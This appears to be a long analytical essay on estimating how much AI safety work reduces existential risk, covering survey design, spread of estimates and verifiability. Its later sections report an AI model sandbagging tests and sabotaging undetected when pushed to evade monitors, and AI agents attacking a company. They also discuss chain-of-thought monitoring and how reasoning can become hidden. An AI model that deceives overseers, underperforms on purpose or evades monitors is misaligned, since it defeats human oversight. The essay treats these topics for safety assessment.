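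The answer to the first question is a share of the risk, so a cut of 1 percentage point from a 20% risk counts as 5%. The answer to the second is in percentage points, and doubling the number of workers raises total research by only 0.58 of a doubling. The third question has a different baseline. If the field is going to grow anyway, the same newcomers add proportionally less. If an analyst shortened all three questions to "the effect of doubling the field", the answers would appear to differ fifteenfold even if the people giving them agreed completely.

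Even a carefully defined condition can produce misleading forecasts. Karger and colleagues give the example of asking how many people will die if the government requires masks, and how many if it doesn't. A forecaster who thinks masks save lives might still give the higher number for the first case, because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. Similarly, safety spending may double because AI systems have begun to do serious damage. Survey designers should ask what would happen if someone doubled the spending immediately and nothing else changed at first.

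Estimates of very small risks can also depend on the format in which people give them. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed to a follow-up survey of the public, in which people gave odds ("1 in X") instead of percentages. Their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect on experts, most of whom already had considered views on the topics, and on superforecasters, who are more used to reasoning with probabilities. Another commenter replied that even a far smaller effect would matter. Estimates in microdooms are probably vulnerable too. Asking some respondents for percentage points and others for microdooms would show whether the answers match.

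Terms that sound precise can also be vague. The median respondent to the informal grantmaking survey thought that improving American AI policy by "5 percentage points" was worth $8.1 million to a good grantmaker. One reader found this absurdly low for a government with a $6 trillion budget. Another thought a 5% improvement would be easy because the government's competence on AI risk was close to zero. The survey included a definition, but the commenter who quoted it thought it was poor.

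### Interest, anchoring and deference

The people who know most about an agenda usually work on it, and their jobs may depend on its reputation. In Sempere's first experiment, one researcher rated one of his own posts much higher than the others did, but rated another of his pieces lower than most of them did. An organiser can ask participants to declare their interests, then report the results with and without participants' estimates for their own work. Excluding these people altogether would lose the best-informed judgements about whether an agenda will succeed.

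Published figures act as anchors, pulling later estimates towards them. Sempere gave his participants summaries of the grants to save time, and some complained that these contained his opinions. He later thought he should have given them only facts and shared his opinions after they had made their own estimates. Anchoring is a greater danger for estimates of leverage because so few figures have been published. Anyone who has read a multiplier of 3 for the years before 2029 will find it hard to arrive at 0.5 or 30.

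When people defer to each other, a group has fewer independent opinions than members. *Timelines to what?* relies on Greenblatt for the forecast of AI abilities, the arguments about leverage and the shares of decision importance, so counting both as support for early scenarios would mostly count one opinion twice. Scoring rules can make this worse by rewarding people who copy others. According to *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), a person who copied the community's median on every question could reach the top 100 on the forecasting site Metaculus within a few months. An organiser can reduce the problem by asking everyone for two numbers, one based on their own understanding of the arguments and one they would act on after considering what others think, and averaging only the first.

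### A protocol that uses both methods

An organiser with a small panel and a few hours of each person's time could estimate leverage as follows, again using the 2035 scenario as the example.

1. **Fix the scenario and the baseline in writing.** AI research becomes fully automated at the end of 2035. The risk is that of a permanent AI takeover, and without the extra work it is 20%. The field otherwise stays at 1,100 people. The extra work is ten researchers who join one agenda today and stay until 2035, and the answer is in microdooms per person. Anyone who rejects the 20% should say so and give the answer for their own figure as well.

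2. **Get both estimates independently.** Half the panel estimates the rise in success, then adoption, then decisiveness. The other half estimates the risk reduction per doubling. Nobody sees any other number yet. If the panel is too small to divide, each person can use both methods on different days, with half starting from each one.

3. **Confront the answers.** Suppose the bottom-up group arrives at 18 microdooms per person and the top-down group at 6.5. The organiser works out what would reconcile them. The rise in success would have to be 0.011 instead of 0.03, or the risk reduction per doubling 2.8 points instead of 1, or the agenda 2.8 times as effective as the average. The panel then discusses which of these is most believable. Simply averaging 18 and 6.5 would skip the useful part of the exercise.

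4. **Record the reasons.** Each person writes down the main argument for every number, what would change it, and whose opinion it relies on. The record keeps the first answers as well as the revised ones, so that readers can see how far the discussion moved people. Someone outside the panel repeats the arithmetic.

5. **Repeat after a delay.** Two or three months later, the panel answers the same questions without looking at its old answers. If people's answers typically change by a factor of 2.8 when they have learned nothing new, the gap between 18 and 6.5 may be mere noise. The organiser can also use the size of these changes when deciding how far to pull the estimate towards a prior. It is a minimum for the error, because a mistake that people make both times won't show up in the comparison.

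## Why the estimates differ by orders of magnitude

Published estimates of how much one AI safety worker reduces risk range from 0.01 to 286 microdooms, an almost 30,000-fold difference. Some estimators expected this kind of spread. *How much does work in AI safety help the world* introduced an early online calculator based on a method by Owen Cotton-Barratt. Users entered the total risk from AI, the share of it that doubling the safety community would avert, and the community's eventual size. Its makers hoped only for an answer accurate to within a few orders of magnitude.

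The lowest figure comes from *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a LessWrong post of April 2026 whose author made a low guess and a central one. In the low guess, 10,000 researchers share a 1% chance of cutting extinction risk by 1 percentage point, which is 0.01 microdooms each. In the central guess, 2,500 researchers share a 50% chance of cutting it by 5 points, which is 10 microdooms each. (The author gave up on a high guess after letting everyone live until the heat death of the universe, which was too much for the calculator.)

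The table puts these guesses and the estimates from five other sources on one scale. The last column lists the assumptions each conversion adds to the source's own inputs.

| Estimate | Method | Original result | Microdooms per worker | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off*, 2021 | What funders should pay | $25 million to $1 billion per basis point | 0.05–2 | A worker costs $500,000 in total |
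| Taylor's career model, 2022 | Bottom-up, average effect | Expected lives saved per researcher | 20 | 20% chance of misalignment, 1,000 researchers |
| Microdoom post, 2023, logarithmic model | Top-down, marginal effect | 49 microdooms | 49 | None |
| Microdoom post, 2023, model of the field so far | Top-down, average effect | 286 microdooms | 286 | None |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, 2026, low | Top-down, average effect | 830 life-years | 0.01 | None |
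| The same post, central | Top-down, average effect | 5 million life-years | 10 | None |
| Hazem, 2026 | Top-down, one early career | As good as donating $13.6 million | 0.04 | None |
| NunoSempere, 2026, written some years earlier | Top-down, average effect | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point | 0.03–20 | Errors in the inputs are independent |

Hazem's result is measured in donations to charities that save a life for about $4,000, so $13.6 million is equivalent to 3,400 lives. The calculator counts 90 billion present and future people as at stake, and 3,400 out of 90 billion is about 0.04 in a million.

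### Differences in what people count

The gap between the low and central guesses in *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* depends on the unit, even though the author's beliefs stay the same. The guesses differ 1,000-fold in microdooms. In life-years per researcher, the author's own unit, they differ 6,000-fold, because in the central guess extinction comes sooner and people live longer, so preventing it saves six times as many years. Per year of research they differ 24,000-fold, because the researchers have twenty years to achieve their effect in the low guess and five in the central one.

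Estimates of risk reduction also need to specify a time period. *Thresholds 1*, a post for the charity evaluator SoGive, collects dollar values that people have put on risk reduction. One person valued a single cut of one basis point at $99 billion or more, and a cut of one basis point in every year's risk for a century at $16 trillion or more. The second value is about 160 times the first, but it covers 100 cuts instead of one.

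In a more extreme case from the same post, humanity could last another 800,000 years but faces a 1 in 6 risk of extinction every century, so it will almost certainly die out early. To gain even a one-basis-point chance of lasting the whole time, people would have to cut the risk by 1,656 basis points, to about 0.11% per century, and keep it there. If the danger instead ends after this century, cutting this century's risk by one basis point raises the chance of lasting the whole time by nearly one basis point. Anyone who equates a microdoom averted this century with a millionth of the whole future is assuming something close to this second case.

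Some of the dollar figures are for other kinds of work, so they don't show how expensive AI safety is. The 2021 thread *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off* mentions a figure of $20 billion per basis point, from an interview with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. That is 200 times what the person who started the thread was comfortable paying. A commenter explained that Cotra was describing research to speed up responses to new pathogens, which she used as a deliberately cautious lower bound, and that she thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective.

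### Marginal effects and return curves

One respondent in the thread gave both a marginal and an average effect. He supposed that effective altruism had $50 billion and estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% if the movement kept all of it, 10.13% if it lost $2 billion and 17% if it lost everything. By his figures, the last $2 billion reduces risk at a cost of $154 million per basis point, compared with an average of $71 million for the whole $50 billion. This twofold gap has the same cause as the sixfold gap between the microdoom post's two models.

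Another respondent first thought well-directed funding could buy a basis point for $50 million. Then he imagined taking $100 million from existing projects in exchange for one basis point, found that he would refuse, and lowered his figure to $25 million.

The assumed return curve usually makes a bigger difference. For example, a straight line and a logarithmic curve with the same total effect give estimates of the next worker's effect that differ by a factor of eight.

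### Two estimates that nearly agree

With Hazem's inputs, the formula for the next worker gives 0.018 microdooms, about half of what the published dollar figure implies. The microdoom post's logarithmic model gives 49, or 2,700 times as much. The table shows the effect of changing Hazem's inputs one at a time.

| Change | Microdooms |
|---|---|
| Hazem's inputs | 0.018 |
| Baseline risk of 25% instead of 0.75% | 0.61 |
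| Newcomer counts as one full unit of effort instead of 0.51 | 1.2 |
| Field size of 350 instead of 15,000 | 52 |

The first change corrects a mistake. In the comments, Hazem agreed that the 0.75% had probably gone unchecked and promised to update the calculator. A reader working on a separate estimate found that it roughly matched the calculator's result with the corrected risk.

The second change removes two discounts. Hazem's newcomer does 1.7 researcher-years of work, but 70% of it would have happened anyway, so the newcomer adds only 0.51 researcher-years (1.7 × 0.30).

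After these changes, almost all of the remaining difference comes from the size of the field. Hazem counts 15,000 accumulated researcher-years, while the microdoom post counts 350 current workers. The two sources disagree about whether old research keeps its value and how much work is still to come. They nearly agree on how much risk each doubling of the field removes, which is 1.25 percentage points in Hazem's corrected version and 1.2 in the microdoom post.

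### How much baseline risk explains

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

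If safety work removes a fixed fraction of the risk, leverage is proportional to these numbers. The leverage estimates of respondents at the 25th and 75th percentiles would then differ by a factor of 3.6, and those of the two most extreme respondents by a factor of 19. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 3.6 covers about an eighth of the distance between 0.01 and 286 microdooms, and a factor of 19 covers less than a third.

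Some of the variation comes from the wording of the question. One respondent put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Others count it as a catastrophe almost by definition. Baseline risk does not directly affect estimates like the microdoom post's, which start from an assumed reduction in percentage points.

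Differences in baseline risk matter much more when the comparison includes outsiders. Most people who attend such a summit have already decided that the risk deserves their careers, and one commenter guessed that the invited group represented about 30% of the thinking on the subject. The leaders' median is about 66 times the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI-caused extinction, partly because the leaders also counted disempowerment and causes other than AI.

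### Disagreement about what the field achieves

The largest real disagreement is about how much the work helps. NunoSempere guesses that the AI safety community has reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, so one person's uncertainty alone spans a factor of 200. SoGive, which commissioned the estimate, suspected that the true reduction could be higher, the community smaller and the average career much shorter, all of which would make risk reduction cheaper. It also suspected that people cost more than he assumed, which would make risk reduction more expensive.

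A respondent in the 2021 thread was far more optimistic. He said he would be at least twice as worried about AI if the research community, about 100 people by his estimate, vanished along with everything it had produced. If the current risk is 10%, that would mean the community had already removed at least 10 percentage points, or 1,000 microdooms per person. Those 10 points are 1,000 times the bottom of NunoSempere's range.

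Safety work may even increase risk. NunoSempere points out that people close to the safety community helped to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success attracted less scrupulous imitators. His range leaves out this possible harm because he considers technical safety research relatively harmless. The table's scale cannot represent the view that the field has done more harm than good.

These quantities are hard to think about even one at a time. A reader of Cotton-Barratt's calculator complained that it had replaced one question that confused her with two more. She got the reply that the new questions were still hard, but that it was substantially easier to tell what range of answers was reasonable.

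Similar estimates are not always independent. *Thresholds 1* took the median of its collected estimates, about $1 billion per basis point, and suggested it as a provisional standard for recommending charities. The person who started the 2021 thread had since warned that his own figures were off-the-cuff and that building too much work on them could lead to a cascade of people copying one another. NunoSempere describes an unpublished set of prices whose author worked backwards from those figures. Another respondent reached $34–340 million by assuming that grants from a fund for the long-term future did 10 to 100 times as much good as grants for global health, though he said this was the wrong way to make the estimate.

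### How uncertainty multiplies

Suppose an estimator is 90% sure that each of her three factors, success, adoption and decisiveness, is within a factor of three of the truth. The product is less certain than any of them. If the errors are independent, some will usually be too high while others are too low, so the product is uncertain by

> 3^√3 = 6.7-fold in either direction.

The top of that range is 45 times the bottom. For an estimate of 50 microdooms, the range would be about 7 to 340. The square root appears because taking logarithms turns multiplied errors into added ones, and the spread of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number.

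If the errors always move together, the product could be off by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 in either direction, a 729-fold range, and the same estimate runs from 2 to 1,350. This could happen if the estimator trusts AI companies too much and the mistake affects every factor. Errors can also offset each other. Someone who underestimates how hard alignment is will set success too high but baseline risk, and therefore decisiveness, too low.

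NunoSempere's estimate shows the rule at work on published inputs.

| Input | Range | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed by the community | 0.01% to 2% | 200 |
| Size of the community | 300 to 10,000 people | 33 |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000 to $150,000 | 2.1 |
| Average career so far | 3 to 7 years | 2.3 |

The cost would be $0.3 million per basis point if every input took its best value and $10.5 billion if every input took its worst, a range of about 33,000-fold. Treating the errors as independent gives a range of about 640-fold, close to the published range of about 700-fold.

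Exact data on pay and careers would narrow the range slightly, from 640-fold to 570-fold, whereas knowing only how much risk the community had removed would narrow it to 40-fold.

### Why the mean is higher than the median

When errors multiply together, the best cases are much further above the median than the worst cases are below it. If a project has a 90% chance of removing 1 microdoom and a 10% chance of removing 200, the median is 1 and the mean is 20.9.

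NunoSempere's range has the same lopsided shape. If we treat it as a 90% range with the median at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, the median is about $47 million per basis point. Spending $47 million then removes 1 basis point in the median case and about 7 on average. More than 60% of that average comes from the most favourable 5% of cases. A funder who maximises expected value should use the average, but she would rely mostly on the part of the distribution she knows least about. Karnofsky's argument for pulling noisy estimates towards a prior applies most strongly here.

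With a fixed budget, she also has to average the risk removed per dollar rather than the cost per basis point. The mean risk removed per dollar corresponds to $6.6 million per basis point. The mean cost is about $340 million per basis point, 52 times as much, although both averages come from the same distribution.

### Averaging experts

Suppose three experts estimate that a worker removes 0.5, 5 and 500 microdooms, respectively. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is 168.5, and the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 10.8.

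The arithmetic mean is appropriate if exactly one of the three experts is right and each is equally likely to be that one. The highest answer then largely determines the mean, so if the third expert doubled hers, the mean would nearly double. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three are estimating the same quantity and each is off by some random factor. It gives something like a median, but it is sensitive to very low answers, and a single answer of zero would make it zero.

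The choice of how to average estimates can change the result by orders of magnitude. The lowest and highest estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers, 0.00002% and 77%, have an arithmetic mean of 38.5% and a geometric mean of 0.04%.

Arithmetic means of ratios can also give opposite answers depending on which scenario is the denominator. Suppose one expert thinks leverage is four times as high in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one, and another thinks it is a quarter as high. The arithmetic mean of 4 and ¼ is 2.1, so 2027 appears to have about twice the leverage. If 2035 leverage is divided by 2027 leverage, the ratios become ¼ and 4, and 2035 appears to have about twice the leverage. The geometric mean is 1 either way.

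### Decisions that survive the spread

Cotton-Barratt's calculator came with a simple test. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they have a lot of influence over the future. Someone whose safety career has much less than a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe could therefore probably use their share of that influence better elsewhere. That threshold is 0.0001 microdooms, and the lowest figure in the table is a hundred times higher, so every estimate passes the test despite the disagreement among the sources. Passing doesn't show that safety work is anyone's best option.

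NunoSempere proposes two limits for funders. The first assumes that funders would willingly spend all their money to bring existential risk down to zero. Dividing the money by the risk gives about $5.4 million per basis point, and he thinks they should eagerly fund anything cheaper. The second assumes the largest effort humanity could plausibly make, about 32 million people at $63,000 a year for 16 years, which would cost $32 trillion. If this took the risk from 100% to zero, each basis point would cost about $3 billion, and he would quickly discard most projects that cost more than that per basis point. His range for AI safety, $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, is below the second limit but includes values on both sides of the first, so a funder who accepts it has no reason to dismiss the whole field but can't tell whether to fund it eagerly.

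*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives a low guess that a year of research saves about one life, slightly less than its estimate for a £3,000 donation to an effective charity. On its central guess, a donor would have to give £62.5 million a year to do as much good. Someone who could donate £50,000 a year therefore can't choose between donating and doing research without deciding which guess is closer to the truth.

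### Ratios between scenarios

Choosing between scenarios requires only the ratio of their estimates, so an error that scales both estimates by the same factor cancels out. If the estimator in the example of the ten extra researchers doubled the agenda's true chance of success in both scenarios, correcting the error lowers her figures from 50 and 18 microdooms to 25 and 9, but the ratio stays at 2.8.

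An error that affects only one scenario does not cancel out of the ratio between scenarios. Forethought warns that over a long period the community could fizzle out, drift away from its values or lose its resources. If the estimator overlooked this, and there is a 50% chance that the agenda collapses before it can help in 2035, the medium figure falls from 18 to 9 while the short figure stays at 50. The ratio of short to medium then doubles from 2.8 to 5.6.

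The ranking of scenarios is therefore more reliable than the individual estimates only if the estimates have enough of their error in common. Suppose, as before, that each scenario's estimate is uncertain by a factor of 6.7 in either direction. The table shows what happens to the ratio of 2.8 as the shared part of that uncertainty grows, measured as a fraction of the variance of the logarithms.

| Shared part | Ratio uncertain by | Range of the ratio |
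|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7-fold | 0.19–41 |
| 50% | 6.7-fold | 0.41–19 |
| 90% | 2.3-fold | 1.2–6.5 |
| All | Nothing | 2.8 |

If the two estimates share less than half of their uncertainty, their ratio is less certain than either estimate on its own. The short scenario stays ahead throughout the range only if they share about 86% or more. That much overlap is plausible for uncertainty about whether the agenda is any good, but much less plausible for uncertainty about who will be building AI in 2035.

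With 90% shared, the ratio is still precise enough for many people to choose which scenario to work on. If these are the only two scenarios, someone who gives the short one more than a 46% chance should work on it even if the ratio is 1.2, and someone who gives it less than 13% should work on the medium one even if the ratio is 6.5. People between those probabilities need a more precise estimate.

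Levels matter again when experts disagree about them. Suppose one expert estimates 40 microdooms for the short scenario and 10 for the medium one, while another estimates 1 and 4. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected values are 20.5 and 7, so the short scenario has almost three times the leverage. A funder who used only the ratios, 4 and ¼, would call the scenarios tied because the ratios cancel. The first expert's estimates count for more because the choice of scenario affects the risk much more if she is right.

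## Can the estimates be checked?

People can't settle disagreements like this one by measuring leverage, partly because only one scenario will occur. If AI systems take over AI research in 2027, nobody will learn what a researcher would have achieved in the 2035 scenario, so no result could confirm or refute the claim that leverage is 2.8 times as high in the short scenario.

Even in the scenario that does occur, no one will be able to observe what would have happened without the safety work. The effects are also tiny. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and one researcher lowers it by ten in a million. Detecting this by the usual standards of a clinical trial would require observing about 25 billion worlds with the researcher and 25 billion without her.

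### What a single outcome can reveal

Bayes's rule shows how much an observer could learn from the one world there is:

> odds after = odds before × P(outcome | higher estimate) ÷ P(outcome | lower estimate)

Suppose she thinks the researcher is equally likely to have removed 10 microdooms or none. The probability of no catastrophe is 0.80001 under the higher estimate and 0.80000 under the lower one. If no catastrophe happens, her confidence in the higher estimate rises from 50% to 50.0003%.

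The table repeats the calculation for larger disagreements, always starting from 50%. The starting risk is 20% in the first two rows and 30% in the last.

| Rival estimates | Confidence in the higher one after survival | After catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher removes 10 microdooms, or none | 50.0003% | 49.999% |
| Ten researchers remove 500 microdooms, or 50 | 50.01% | 49.94% |
| The whole field removes 10 percentage points, or 1 | 53% | 41% |

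Catastrophe would be better evidence than survival because it is less likely, but there might be nobody left to use it. Even the last row depends on both sides agreeing about what the risk would have been without the field. If the optimist about the field puts that risk at 39% and the pessimist puts it at 30%, then both expect a risk of 29% with the field, and neither outcome would favour either view.

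### Success, adoption and decisiveness

The separate factors of a bottom-up estimate are easier to test. To test the probability of success, an estimator can name a milestone and a date before the work begins. For example, a monitoring agenda might count as successful if its monitor catches 90% of sabotage attempts in an unseen test by the end of 2027. One result is weak evidence about whether an 18% forecast was right, but thirty results are more useful. If thirty unrelated agendas each have an 18% chance of success, about five should succeed, so twelve successes would suggest that the forecasts were too low.

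This tests the chance of success, but the formula uses the increase in that chance from extra work. A funder with more good proposals than money could measure the increase by choosing which ones to fund at random and tracking the unfunded applicants too. If a grant raises the chance of reaching a milestone from 5% to 30%, about 35 funded and 35 unfunded applicants would usually be enough to detect the effect. In the running example, ten extra researchers raised the chance from 16% to 18%, and detecting that would take about 5,500 of each.

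Checking estimates of adoption mostly requires finding out what developers do, and outsiders are starting to get the access they need. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can access unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. They will test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

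An estimator could use such reports to score her forecasts about OpenAI, but she would learn nothing from them about a developer that gives outsiders no access. Such a developer may be the one that matters in the 2035 scenario.

Decisiveness can hardly be tested. The best available evidence comes from incidents that stopped short of catastrophe, such as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* notes that much of what people know about the attack comes from reasoning the agents wrote down. Readable reasoning therefore helped investigators after the attack, but this doesn't show how often it would prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen.

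### The rule about written reasoning

A rule OpenAI has adopted for training its models shows how hard it is to check even the easier factors. Current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that people can monitor this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that this opportunity may be fragile. They recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

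The danger comes from reinforcement learning, in which automated graders score a model's work and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the graders also score the reasoning, a model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while still misbehaving, so the rule is to hide the reasoning from them.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, gives guidelines for safer training. They include a rule that automated graders should not be able to see a model's reasoning, as The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. But OpenAI already had a policy against grading the reasoning when it discovered that graders had accidentally done so while training several released models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*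 mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. A forecaster who had predicted that OpenAI would adopt the policy would have been right, even though OpenAI did not always follow it. Forecasters who estimate the probability of adoption therefore have to specify whether they mean having a policy or always following it.

It is even harder to tell whether the rule works. OpenAI had earlier found that reinforcement learning, at the scale it then used, did not appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated the models' poor control over their own reasoning as reassuring.

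OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because it can control its reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in ordinary text.

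OpenAI also changed the model's architecture, so this doesn't show that the rule failed. Understanding AI explains that Astra passes information from later layers back to earlier ones, so it can do more computation before it writes each piece of text. In one independent test, its odds of completing a reasoning task without written reasoning were 8.6 times those of the next best model. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI replied that the depth of computation in Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

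OpenAI's later study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that some architecture changes, and base models that predict text better, improve a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps. It also found that reinforcement learning and training data written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes.

Suppose monitors caught 80% of bad behaviour in an older model and catch 60% in a new one. (These numbers are invented.) OpenAI's rule against training with graders that read a model's reasoning kept the catch rate 20 percentage points higher if monitors would have caught only 40% without it, but had no effect if they would have caught 60% anyway. To find out, OpenAI would have to train a second copy of the new model with such graders. Researchers could run that experiment on small models, but the result might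 not hold for large ones.

Even if the rule works, we don't know whether it would be decisive. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor, so there may be less misbehaviour to catch. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But if the monitors that raised those flags rely on the models' reasoning, part of the drop could be due to the monitors missing more misbehaviour.

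Safety experts told Fortune (2026) they feared that competitors would copy Astra's architecture and develop it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. In that case, every developer could obey the rule without preventing any catastrophes.

### A stand-in for risk removed per doubling

A top-down estimator can't observe how much risk each doubling of the field removes. She could instead choose a safety problem that researchers can measure, and record how much each doubling of effort improves the result. Her estimate for that problem would then be

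> risk removed per doubling = improvement per doubling × risk removed per unit of improvement

Suppose researchers double the work on monitoring from 50 to 100 researcher-years, and the share of sabotage attempts that monitors miss falls from 40% to 30%. If missing every attempt would add 10 percentage points of risk compared with missing none, and risk rises in proportion to the share missed, the doubling reduced risk by 1 point. If missing every attempt would add only 1 point, the doubling reduced risk by 0.1 points. Tests can measure how much monitoring improved, but researchers still have to guess how much risk depends on it. The result also covers only one problem, so an estimate for the whole field would need similar figures for the others.

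Monitorability is a good candidate for checking because OpenAI has released data and code for many of its tests and published results for models from o3 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI also evaluates monitorability during training and before release, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But models change while researchers work. Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a simple comparison of their scores would suggest that the latest safety work made monitorability worse.

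Testing old and new monitoring methods on the same model would solve part of this problem. If the newer methods catch more, research has improved monitoring. But risk depends on whether the methods improve faster than new models make monitoring harder, which a test on one model can't measure.

The result can even change sign depending on which problem the estimator chooses. Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor but also much harder to trick into breaking its rules. An estimator who looked only at how hard it is to trick would see rapid progress. She would also have few data points, since the safety field went through only about one and a half doublings between 2022 and 2025.

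### The record of similar forecasts

Funders have checked some of their own forecasts about grants. These forecasts are more like the success and adoption factors than like microdooms. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reviews predictions made by staff at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of the 1,345 that were ready for scoring, they had marked 743 as true or false.

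The predictions had a Brier score of 0.217. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that didn't as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score has three parts:

> 0.217 = 0.004 (miscalibration) − 0.037 (resolution) + 0.250 (uncertainty of the events)

Staff forecasts were well calibrated overall. Events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time, although staff were overconfident when they gave probabilities of 90% or more. Their resolution, which measures how well they separated events that would happen from those that wouldn't, was only about 15% of the maximum possible score of 0.250. This matters for anyone using leverage estimates to choose between projects, because a funder can have well-calibrated forecasts and still be poor at picking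 out the best grants.

Accuracy did not clearly depend on how far ahead staff were forecasting, but only 13% of the predictions looked four or more years ahead. The results may also be biased. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and staff were leaving many overdue predictions unscored until the grant came up for renewal. If failed grants are less likely to come up for renewal, the scored predictions will include too many successes.

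GiveWell did a similar review of 660 grant forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023, of which only 198 had results. It considered its score reasonable but thought it still had a lot to do before forecasting became really useful.

Records of longer-range forecasts are worse. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at past attempts to forecast ten or more years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many forecasts were too vague to score, and the information needed to score even a precise one could be hard to find. To leave a better record of leverage forecasts, estimators would have to write down now how to score them in 2035.

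Even if people who forecast the near future well are also better judges of distant risks, funders cannot yet use short-run accuracy to choose between the superforecasters' and the specialists' estimates of baseline risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to its persuasion tournament compared the two groups on the 38 questions that had known outcomes. It found no clear difference in accuracy, although the specialists had given much higher estimates of long-run risk. It also found that the more accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried about AI. With so few questions, the study could have missed a modest relationship.

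Researchers can sometimes estimate what a past safety effort achieved. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Atmospheric scientists later simulated a world without that agreement, in which about two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. They could do this because they had measured the chemical reactions and could test their model against the real atmosphere. A similar study of AI safety would need a model of how AI systems come to take control, and there are no past takeovers to test it against.

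### Checks for contradictions

An estimator can always check whether her numbers are coherent, meaning that they could all be true together. She could ask:

- **Do the effects add up to more than the total risk?** If the remaining risk is 20% and each new researcher removes 50 microdooms, 4,000 of them would remove all of it. She has to believe that the effect per person will fall well before then.
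- **Do the scenarios match the overall risk?** If she gives the 2027 scenario a 20% chance and a 40% risk, and the 2035 scenario an 80% chance and a 15% risk, the overall risk is 20%. She can't also say that it is 10%.
- **Do both methods give the same answer?** The gains from doubling each agenda in turn have to add up to the risk removed by doubling the whole field.
- **Does she give the same answer a month later?** In the earlier panel example, where answers typically changed by a factor of 2.8 without new information, each answer had a random error of about a factor of two.
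- **Has she allowed for evidence she expects to see?** Suppose she gives an agenda an 18% chance of success. She thinks it has a 30% chance of reaching an early milestone, after which she would say 40%, and she would say 15% if it missed. Those answers average 22.5%, so at least one of her numbers is wrong. If she keeps the others, she should fall to about 9% after a miss.

The last check is especially useful because it makes her say in advance how much a milestone will matter. Otherwise she could treat success as strong evidence for the agenda and explain away failure.

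An estimate can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Suppose one person thinks the baseline risk is 2% and another thinks it is 20%, but they agree on everything else, including that a method would prevent a quarter of catastrophes. The second person's estimate of leverage will be ten times the first's, and both sets of numbers can be coherent. Reciprocal scoring has a similar limit, since two groups can agree on the wrong number.

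### Whether an unverifiable number helps

A funder has to divide her money even if she can't verify the estimates. The best argument for a coherent estimate is that she can see how to revise it when she gets new information. Suppose she assumed a 50% chance that companies would adopt a method, and outside evaluators then discover that the main company has dropped it. She can lower that one number and see whether the grant still makes sense. If she had relied on a general impression, she would first have to work out what it was based on to know how much to change it.

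Other fields also build arguments about rare disasters from evidence about their parts. A safety case is a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. OpenAI wants to move towards safety cases for AI training but says they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. Someone estimating leverage could use this format without claiming as much rigour as those fields.

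The argument against checking the estimates against each other is that people may mistake coherence for accuracy. If the bottom-up and top-down estimates disagree, the estimator has to change one of her numbers. She can compare her estimate of success with milestones and her estimate of adoption with evaluators' reports, but no evidence can contradict her estimate of decisiveness, so that is the easiest to change. The two methods will then agree only because she adjusted her least certain number until they did. Someone who uses ranges of probabilities would add that many different sets of numbers pass every check, so passing is no reason to choose one set over another.

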